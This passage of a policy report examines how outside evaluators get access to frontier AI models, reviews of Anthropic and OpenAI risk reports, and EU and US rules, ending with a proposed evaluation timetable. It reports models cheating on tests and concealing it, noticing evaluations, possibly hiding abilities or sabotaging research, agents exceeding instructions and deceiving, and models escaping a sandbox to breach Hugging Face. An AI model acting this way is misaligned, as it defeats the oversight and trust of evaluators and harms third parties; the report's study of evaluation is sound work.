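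In practice, most outsiders get much less than this. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that access was often limited to black-box queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. It also noted that some companies, including Google DeepMind, typically don't name the outsiders they work with.

### Recorded evaluation times

Public reports describe the form of evaluators' access more often than its length in days. One of the clearer records is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports that Apollo Research got a first early version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time, so it gave no formal assessment.

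METR reviewed Anthropic's documents on the same model after its release. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and warned that the model's awareness of tests may have weakened the alignment assessment. The full review (METR, 2026) also drew on METR's own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. METR had not collected these measurements for the review, so it could start with some evidence of its own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report, on whether the model could automate research and development.

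The main difficulty in evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol was probably the model's cheating rather than a lack of time. The model exploited bugs in METR's test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

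The table also includes two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed about two weeks later.

| Model | Evaluator | Form of access | Timing | What remained open |
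|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | Before release, from 12 days ahead | Whether the model was aligned |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR | Unredacted sabotage report | After release, review published 29 days after the report's first version | How much awareness of tests distorted the results |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | METR | Risk report and some non-public material | After release, review published 8 May 2026 | Whether the risk was very low, judging by Anthropic's evidence alone |
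| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning, written answers | Before release, report dated 26 June 2026 | How long a task the model could complete |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research | Early access to the model | Before release | Whether the model noticed tests without mentioning them |
| Claude Mythos 5 and newer models | AISI | Cybersecurity tests | Dispute reported in October 2026 | Why the newer models behaved better |
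| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Jurkovic and colleagues | Internal version of the risk report | Review published 67 days after the public report | Whether the models were misaligned |
| Anthropic's models of July 2026 | METR | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Review published 83 days after the public report | Whether the models had crossed an early-warning threshold |

The gaps of 29, 67 and 83 days include waiting, negotiation and the developer's own review of the text, so they are a better guide to when the public learns something than to how long an evaluation takes.

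METR has also tried assessing companies rather than single models. In early 2026 it examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary, dates the assessment to 16 February to 16 March. METR published the results on 19 May. In its June progress report, METR (2026) showed incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent had knowingly exceeded the user's instructions and one for how deceptive it had been.

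METR prefers periodic assessments like this to a single test at each release. The strongest reason is that a developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before customers do. A model could sabotage the developer's research during that time, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it.

### METR's October 2026 review

The risk report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. A commentary written the next day, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

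Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment that appears only in particular situations could still exist, but Anthropic expects little harm from it, partly because monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes would probably limit the damage. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may hide more ability or notice tests more often than it believes, and may change suddenly as they get larger.

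An evaluator could test each of these claims with a different form of access. Fine-tuning might reveal hidden abilities, activations and earlier versions might reveal hidden misalignment, and logs would show how much the monitoring misses. Jurkovic and colleagues had none of this access and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They describe their review as relatively lightweight.

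Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are consistent, because a model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its aims are. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, and if the methods can't detect a higher risk, the next report might look much the same even after the risk has risen. The review came out more than three months after mid-July, which is a long time for a conclusion that depends on what models can't yet do.

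Some examples withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who carefully read all 186 public pages would have formed too favourable an impression, and outsiders still can't see the examples. This is a good reason to let at least one outsider read the full version, even if they get no other access.

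In May, METR had similarly agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not think Anthropic's report showed this. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Its own test results helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

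A reviewer who has only the developer's documents can find errors and gaps, which is very useful, but needs evidence from another source to judge whether the conclusion is true.

### What developers withhold, and the terms evaluators accept

Five days before METR's October review appeared, Anthropic announced much wider access for future work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like". The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

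Anthropic keeps some information private because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are reasonable, since a description of a gap in the monitoring could help someone exploit it, and a competitor would learn a lot from a list of training methods that worked. The company's answer is to let evaluators see such material and publish their reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

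The terms on publication have also changed. Anthropic could veto or redact the October review. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after the company's feedback. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can still require redactions. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were stricter. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

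OpenAI approved an unflattering post, so the approval requirement doesn't necessarily suppress bad news. METR also argued, Transformer reports, that OpenAI had detected and disclosed the cheating, which was a good sign of its ability to catch worse problems. Still, readers can't know how many findings an evaluator left out because it expected the company to object. An evaluator that wants early access to the next model also has some reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

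The wider access soon led to a problem with publishing the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions had occurred, and describe in general terms the important evidence it couldn't show.

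With that evidence, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen little in October, when it could publish everything it wrote. It had seen far more by November, but most of its best evidence stayed private, so outsiders have to take much of its assessment on trust.

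Cotra thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then check the reasoning, and it would be easier to tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also wants AI companies to learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, and says public reports are the main way they do this.

That last benefit is close to what Anthropic wants to avoid. A company could publish how it monitors its models without helping competitors build stronger ones, so the case for openness there is very good. The case is harder to make for evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research, because the facts that show the risk may also help a competitor go faster. A sensible compromise would be to require the developer to give the evaluator a reason for each redaction, and to let the evaluator say publicly whether the reason is convincing.

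These arrangements are still mostly voluntary, so a company that regrets giving evaluators access can offer worse terms next time. Some lawmakers have begun to write legal duties to admit evaluators.

### Which limits a deadline could ease

Outside evaluations fall short because evaluators get access late, because the access is shallow, or because nobody has a good method yet. Most of the cases above involve at least two of these problems.

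Deadlines help most with the problem of late access. If Apollo had received Claude Opus 4.6 eight weeks before release rather than 12 days, it would have had time to try at least some of the experiments it thought necessary. Those experiments might still have failed, because a model is hard to examine when it treats a situation as a possible test, however much time the evaluator has. For risks that arise inside the company, access can meet a deadline tied to public release and still come too late, so it is better to set the deadline by the start of internal use.

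A deadline helps with shallow access only if the law also lists what the developer must provide, much as a delivery date for platform data needs a list of tables and fields. If the law set only a date, a developer could comply by opening its public chatbot to evaluators three months early. Jurkovic and colleagues would not have learned how well Anthropic's monitoring worked from six more weeks with the same document.

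The list has to exist well before the deadline, because a developer can't hand over logs it never kept or training versions it has deleted. Requests with a deadline may also reveal incidents that a developer has missed, if other companies' records are in a similar state to Anthropic's. The fourth cybersecurity incident went unnoticed from January until Anthropic had to prepare transcripts for METR.

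Immature methods are the hardest of the three problems. Cotra writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are mostly too imprecise to verify. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. More time might have let METR repair the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, but a later model could find new bugs.

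Early and regular access would probably help researchers develop better methods over several years, since they need models to practise on. A deadline for the verdict could hinder that work, because an evaluator who must declare a model safe or unsafe by a fixed date will be tempted to present a weak test as conclusive. Any timetable should therefore require the developer to give access by a set date, but let the evaluator report that the model's safety is still undetermined.

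## Laws that already open AI systems to outsiders

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) by designating it as a very large online search engine. From around the start of 2027, outside researchers will have a legal right to some of the data OpenAI holds about it. The EU's AI Act allows access to the model itself, but only for evaluators the Commission appoints. US state laws mostly require developers to describe whatever outside testing they have chosen to allow.

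### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. That is more than three times the DSA's threshold, so designation depended on whether a chatbot can be a search engine. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the legal definition, which covers services that let people search, in principle, all websites and that return results "in any format". The Commission found that ChatGPT meets this definition as a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

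Mast (2026), who studies media regulation at a German research institute, finds this defensible in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, because the definition does not require a list of links and many people use chatbots as search engines. Mast also expects the Commission to designate other chatbots with search functions once they have enough users. A court could still disagree with this reading of the definition. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) noted in February that no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI, and Amazon and Zalando have challenged their own designations. OpenAI said it was preparing to comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

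Sources give three dates for when the duties begin. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* says the end of November, The Irish Times says the end of December, and the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says "by January 2027". The law allows four months from the day the company receives notice, so November is a miscount. Either of the other two could be right, depending on when OpenAI received the notice, but for a researcher they differ by a few days at most. The Commission had not published the decision when Mast commented on it on 2 September.

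### What researchers can ask of OpenAI

Researchers can ask OpenAI directly for data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. A social network has millions of public posts, but ChatGPT has much less public data because most conversations are private and each answer is generated only when someone asks a question.

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible". Verfassungsblog (2025) argues for a broad reading that includes whatever a platform itself displays to the public. That reading arguably covers the answers ChatGPT gives to anyone who asks. If so, the Commission's position that X may not ban eligible researchers from scraping might also protect a team that uses software to ask ChatGPT 10,000 questions and collect the replies. Nobody has tested this, and X is still contesting the Commission's reading in court.

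Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the DSA could let outsiders use internal data to examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects the visibility of news publishers. A team studying an election could ask which websites ChatGPT cited in answers about the candidates during the last month of the campaign. It could also ask for the changelog, to see whether OpenAI altered the search function in that time. Because ChatGPT now carries advertising in Europe, researchers might also request data on ad targeting and prices.

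The research must concern systemic risks, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says include illegal content and harm to elections, public security, minors, mental well-being and fundamental rights such as consumer protection. A study of whether ChatGPT misleads shoppers would fit easily, but a study of whether the model hides its abilities from OpenAI's own testers has no obvious place on the list unless the applicant can show a link to public security. Applications to study some of the central questions in alignment evaluation could therefore be rejected before anyone discusses data.

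The designation also applies only to ChatGPT as a service, so it gives researchers no right of access to a model that OpenAI is still testing or uses only internally.

### Whether the chat function is covered

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that the designation leaves most of ChatGPT's conversations uncovered. In Stan's example, the DSA should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

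This boundary would be hard to apply, because the same model answers both questions and they can come up in the same conversation. It would also exclude some of the most important conversations. Someone in a mental health crisis may talk to ChatGPT for hours without the model searching the web, and harm to mental well-being is one of the risks the DSA names.

Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still be covered as a "related system", because OpenAI must assess risks from both its service and its related systems. The Commission's announcement gives this reading some support, since it mentions powers to investigate "any related system" where applicable. Their comparison with Snapchat is weaker support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which suggests that the strictest rules can apply to one of a company's features and not another.

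The opposite view is that calling ChatGPT a search engine already stretches the term. Barata, an expert quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, would separate tools that only help users search from those that give elaborate answers, even if the answers began with a search. Even some answers that draw on the web would then not count as search.

The broader reading seems better for data access, because a researcher can't assess the risks of the search function without seeing what the model does with the results. But this reading is far from certain, so a cautious applicant would tie the request to search, for example by asking for complete conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web at least once. A study of conversations without search would have to rely on the "related systems" argument alone.

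If the coordinator accepts that argument, OpenAI will have trouble objecting through the amendment procedure, because neither of the procedure's two grounds applies. OpenAI would probably have to argue in an Irish court that the data fall outside the designation.

### Whether a right to data includes experiments

Article 40 almost certainly gives no right to run new experiments on OpenAI's internal systems, as an alignment evaluator would want to. The examples of data in the European Commission's delegated regulation are all records that a company already has. The regulation mentions the results of A/B tests, for instance, but not running new ones. A company can also ask for a request to be amended if the data do not exist, as would be the case for the results of an experiment nobody has run.

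Connecting a researcher to an unfiltered version of the model would not turn the model's future answers into existing data. The best counterargument is that the regulation's list of ways to give access ends with "other access modalities to be set up or facilitated by the data provider", which a researcher might say includes such a connection. But the listed modalities are all ways of reaching the data named in the request.

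The model's weights are a very large file, so on a literal reading a researcher could request them. OpenAI would cite trade secrets and security, and a coordinator seems very unlikely to overrule it. The applicant would also have to show that a study of risks in the EU could not be done with anything less than the weights.

Researchers can still get fairly close to an experiment by requesting the results of a developer's own tests. Mast notes that chatbot developers test their services under laboratory conditions. The results are existing data, so a team could ask what OpenAI found when it tested how a new version treats vulnerable users, although OpenAI would have chosen the tests.

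The other way is to run the experiment on the public product. A team could open 200 ordinary accounts, send each a slightly different version of the same conversation, and then apply for OpenAI's internal records of those accounts. The records might show which version of the model replied, whether a filter was triggered and whether the model searched the web. Since the accounts belong to the researchers, the request would raise few privacy problems. But OpenAI may have deleted the records by the time a coordinator approves the application.

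Article 40(3) also lets the Commission and the national coordinator require OpenAI to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. OpenAI must carry out its own risk assessment once a year and, as Slaughter and May note, before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This is the only duty here that applies before a launch.

### The Irish decision and its earliest date

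The designated company is OpenAI Ireland Limited, so Coimisiún na Meán decides on applications for ChatGPT's internal data. If a researcher applies on 4 January 2027 and the regulator takes the full 80 working days, the reasoned request will go to OpenAI around 29 April, allowing for Irish public holidays. If OpenAI disputes it at every stage, the procedure could last until about the end of August.

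Researchers may be able to apply sooner. The delegated regulation defines a data provider as a company the Commission has designated, and OpenAI has met that definition since August. But Coimisiún na Meán could reply that it cannot demand data under a duty that does not apply yet. Applicants would also have to work without OpenAI's data catalogue.

Even April is optimistic, given the procedure's first ten months. By then, OpenAI may have replaced the version that prompted the study. Applicants should name the versions they want to study and ask the coordinator early on whether OpenAI can be told to keep the records.

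### Evaluators sent by the European Commission

Mast suggests that the AI Act could deal with risks from the model while the DSA covers the service as people use it. Oddly, under this division, independent researchers have a right to data about the service, but only the Commission has a right to test the model.

The Commission would normally start by using Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this is not enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission can, but doesn't have to, appoint outside experts for the evaluation, from the panel or elsewhere.

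Unlike researchers under Article 40 of the DSA, the experts can run the model as often as they need within the period the Commission sets in its request. A developer that refuses information or access risks a one-off fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is probably a stronger means of pressure.

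The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. As of early December, no evaluation under Article 92 seems to have been made public. This is only weak evidence that none has begun, because Articles 91 and 92 do not require the Commission to announce a request, and developers have little reason to announce one themselves. Four months is also a short time for a procedure that normally starts with a request for documents.

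Independent researchers have no right of access under either article, but they can send worrying findings to the scientific panel, which may issue an alert.

### What the Code of Practice promises

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises to external evaluators. One of the four main risks the chapter covers is losing control of a model, so alignment evaluations fall within its scope.

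Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risks before they release it. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early on, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, they must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

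The Code also says evaluators need adequate time, and gives at least 20 business days as a guide for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had less than half that time, 12 calendar days, between receiving its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the model's release. The figure is only a guide, so a developer can argue that a simple test needs less time. It also applies to how long an evaluation should last, not to how many days before release the evaluator must receive the model.

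Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. This access includes the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk.

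The limit on publication delays is the firmest time limit in the Code, and it helps evaluators whose contracts require a company's approval to publish. Anthropic could still have redacted METR's evidence in November if it could show that publication would increase the risk. It is debatable whether helping competitors build stronger models counts as such an increase.

Independent researchers can apply to be evaluators under the Code, but they have no right to be chosen. The developer decides how many evaluators are adequate and who qualifies, and rejected applicants cannot appeal. Breaking the Code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that ignores it loses an easy way to show that it complies with the AI Act. The Commission must also take commitments made under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

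### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

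The law does not require developers to involve outsiders. A developer could satisfy this part of the law by reporting that no outsider tested the model, as long as its framework had not promised otherwise. Developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so skipping promised outside testing could break the law, which gives a careful company a reason to promise less. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

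A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly audit by an independent third party, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The developer would have hired the auditor, and the bill would not have given researchers access to pursue their own questions.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it close to California's law, so it also requires disclosure about third-party assessment but not the assessment itself. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts the legislature originally passed.

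Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious safety incidents to the authorities, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither sets a deadline for giving evaluators access, because neither requires developers to let them in. Outsiders instead gain a public record. If a developer reports four outside evaluators for one model and none for the next, journalists and lawmakers can ask why.

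### The federal bill with a daily penalty

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. It would create a testing programme at the US Department of Energy and ban companies from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part. On request, they would have to hand over material such as code, training data and weights. Companies that broke these rules would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

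For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, or $100 million a day, this minimum would be 1% of daily revenue for each day in breach. At that rate, the total would take three years to reach the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover. The ban on release would probably matter more than the money, since a company that cannot sell its new model loses income from the first day.

The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it passed, it would give access to government testers rather than independent researchers, so a university team would gain no access from it.

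### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

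A company that has signed the Paris Call can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the call adds little to the Code of Practice, which at least describes the versions that evaluators should get.

### Who gets in, and who does not

| Instrument | Who gets in | To what | By when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, public data | Researchers who meet the conditions | Data that is public on ChatGPT's interface | "Without undue delay", from around 1 January 2027 | Up to 6% of annual turnover, or a daily penalty by decision of the Commission |
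| DSA, internal data | Vetted researchers | Existing data on systemic risks in the EU | Date in the reasoned request | Same |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The model, including source code and weights | Date in each request | Up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million |
| Code of Practice | Evaluators the developer selects | Versions with and without safeguards, written reasoning | No date, with 20 business days as a guide for an evaluation | None of its own |
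| SB 53 | Nobody | Public statements about third-party testing | At release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Nobody | Public statements about third-party testing | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | US government testers | Code, training data and weights on request | Before release | At least $1 million a day |
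| Paris Call | Outside testers "where appropriate" | Not specified | No date | None |

The DSA is the only law in force that gives independent researchers an enforceable right to pursue their own question, and that right covers only data. Researchers have no right to query a version of a model without safeguards, fine-tune a model or examine its activations. They also have no right to anything about an unreleased model, or to anything from a developer whose services the Commission has not designated.

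A chatbot can also come under the DSA as part of a larger service. The Irish Times notes, for example, that X's chatbot Grok already faces an investigation under the law. But a developer that sells its model mainly to other businesses, or whose chatbot has 40 million monthly users in the EU, may never have to give researchers access under Article 40, however capable the model is. A threshold based on user numbers is sensible for a law about the spread of illegal content, but it is a poor guide to whether a model might deceive the people who test it.

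## Setting a deadline for the outside evaluation of a frontier model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). If a researcher had applied to test it that day, and an authority had 80 working days to decide, as under the DSA, the decision would be due on 24 December. But OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026), so the researcher could get permission to test GPT-6 Astra five weeks after it had been superseded.

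| Developer | Earlier model | Next model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 75 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 84 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 154 days |

The date for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Google's figure is a year old and depends on what counts as a release, because Google had offered an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro since 25 March 2025. Counting from that date would make the gap 238 days.

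Developers do not always release a new model to everyone at once. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a launch in stages, and Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations. A law therefore needs to define release, for example as the first day that anyone other than the developer and its evaluators can use the model.

### A seven-week timetable

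The timetable below is an illustration. Some of its parts come from bills or published proposals, but the timetable as a whole does not. The developer must notify an authority when it has a version it expects to release. The dates assume it gives notice on Monday 1 March 2027 and ignore public holidays.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve evaluators | Authority | Before any notice, for two years at a time | Already done |
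| Give working access | Developer | 5 working days | 8 March |
| Test the model | Evaluators | At least 20 working days | 5 April |
| Reply to the draft report | Developer | 5 working days | 12 April |
| Publish the report | Evaluators | 5 working days | 19 April |

The whole process takes 35 working days, or 49 days including weekends. If OpenAI had given notice of GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, the report would have appeared by 22 October, 26 days before the successor's release. For the report to appear before Astra's release, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 16 July.

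Approving evaluators in advance keeps the slowest step from delaying a model's evaluation. An authority can take 16 weeks to check an organisation's security, expertise and finances if no model is waiting, much as financial regulators check a budgeting app before it can read any accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar accreditation programme, with several tiers and specialities. A two-year approval is a compromise, because an organisation's staff and funding change, but yearly renewal would take up too much of a small team's time.

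The five-day limit for access is the least supported by evidence, since developers don't publish how long it takes to set evaluators up. Five days should be enough if the accounts, computers and test environment already exist, because the developer's own safety staff are using the model by then. A developer that has never admitted evaluators would need months to set these up, so the law should give it a separate deadline for doing so.

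The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 working days as a guide for outside evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, and can mostly find only obvious problems. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

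Even 20 days is near the bottom of the useful range. *Frontier AI Auditing* rates an audit of a few weeks as "limited assurance". Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment. The next level of assurance takes months. The evaluators should therefore keep their access for as long as the developer uses the model, and update their report when they learn more.

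Five working days is a short time for a company's lawyers to review a critical report, but the delay of up to 30 business days that the Code allows would take up 42 of the 75 calendar days between OpenAI's two models. The company's reply should cover only factual errors and requests for redaction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining the right to redact narrowly and having the evaluator tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

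In the last five days, the authority rules on any disputed redactions. If the ruling is late, the evaluators publish without the disputed passages, mark the gaps, and fill them in later if the ruling allows it.

### Whether the release should wait

A law can forbid a developer from releasing a model until the evaluation is over, or it can allow the release and charge the developer a daily penalty if evaluators can't get access. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal has both a ban and a penalty.

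Suppose a new model earns its developer $20 million a day. The developer expects an unfavourable report to cost it $2 million a day, and the penalty for refusing access is $1 million a day. The penalty is the minimum in the Senate bill, and the other numbers are invented. If the model is already on sale, refusal is profitable. Over 75 days the developer pays $75 million and avoids losing $150 million. To deter refusal, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million a day, but the authority can't know that, because only the developer has a good idea of how bad the report would be.

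If the release has to wait for the evaluation, each day the developer refuses access costs it $20 million, however bad it expects the report to be. The authority doesn't have to estimate anything, and the developer has a strong reason to give access on the first day.

The disadvantage is that the developer also loses money when other people cause delays. If an understaffed authority takes two weeks too long to settle a dispute, the developer loses $280 million. An evaluator who could block a release by withholding approval would have enormous power over the company and would be under just as much pressure to approve.

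Waiting can also keep people on a worse model. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On that evidence, a five-week delay would have left users with the less well-behaved model. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It's therefore unclear whether waiting would have made the public safer.

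A reasonable compromise is that the developer must wait until the evaluators have had working access for 20 working days, but may then release the model whatever the evaluators have found. If the evaluators find something alarming, they tell the authority, which decides under its other powers whether to intervene. If the authority misses one of its own deadlines, the developer may go ahead.

Even a five-week wait is a heavy burden for a minor model. The waiting rule could apply only to models that reach a high-risk level. For other models, the law could require access after release and enforce it with daily penalties. OpenAI itself announced the "Critical" rating two days before the release, but a developer would have less reason to rate its models honestly if a high rating meant a five-week wait. The authority would therefore need the power to overrule the rating.

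### Cooperation, a dispute over secrets, and refusal

Suppose a high-risk model falls under the waiting rule and the developer gives notice on 1 March.

A cooperative developer might give access two days later, on 3 March. The 20 working days end on 31 March, and the model goes on sale the next day. The developer corrects a setting that the evaluators misread, and the report appears by 14 April with the developer's reply attached. The first customers are without the report for about two weeks.

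In the second case, the developer gives access to the model on 8 March but refuses to show its activations, arguing that they would reveal how it built the model. The evaluators start on everything else. A technical referee appointed by the authority has five working days to decide, and rules on 15 March that the evaluators may study the activations on the developer's premises without copying them. The developer arranges this by 17 March, so the 20 days for studying the activations end on 14 April, and the release moves from 6 April to 15 April.

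The developer loses seven working days of sales because of the dispute. It could have avoided the delay by offering supervised access on 8 March. If the referee had agreed with the developer, the release date would have stayed the same, and the report would have listed the question that the evaluators couldn't answer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends fast, independent mediation of such disputes. Under the DSA, starting and holding a mediation can take 60 working days (84 days including weekends), longer than GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's newest model in that line.

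In the third case, the developer refuses all access. It can't legally release the model, so the simplest outcome is that it grants access after all. If it releases the model anyway on 6 April, the authority charges a daily penalty and can use whatever power it has to restrict sales. The evaluators then test the public version and publish their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if a developer claimed its monitoring worked but wouldn't show the logs, the auditor would report the claim as unsupported.

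None of this would put pressure on a developer that has no assets or important customers in the country. A small country that required developers to delay releases might get new models later than its neighbours, or not at all. The rule would work only in a market too important for developers to skip, such as the United States or the EU.

### Models that never go on sale

A model that a developer uses only internally has no release date from which to count a deadline. Such models can still do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

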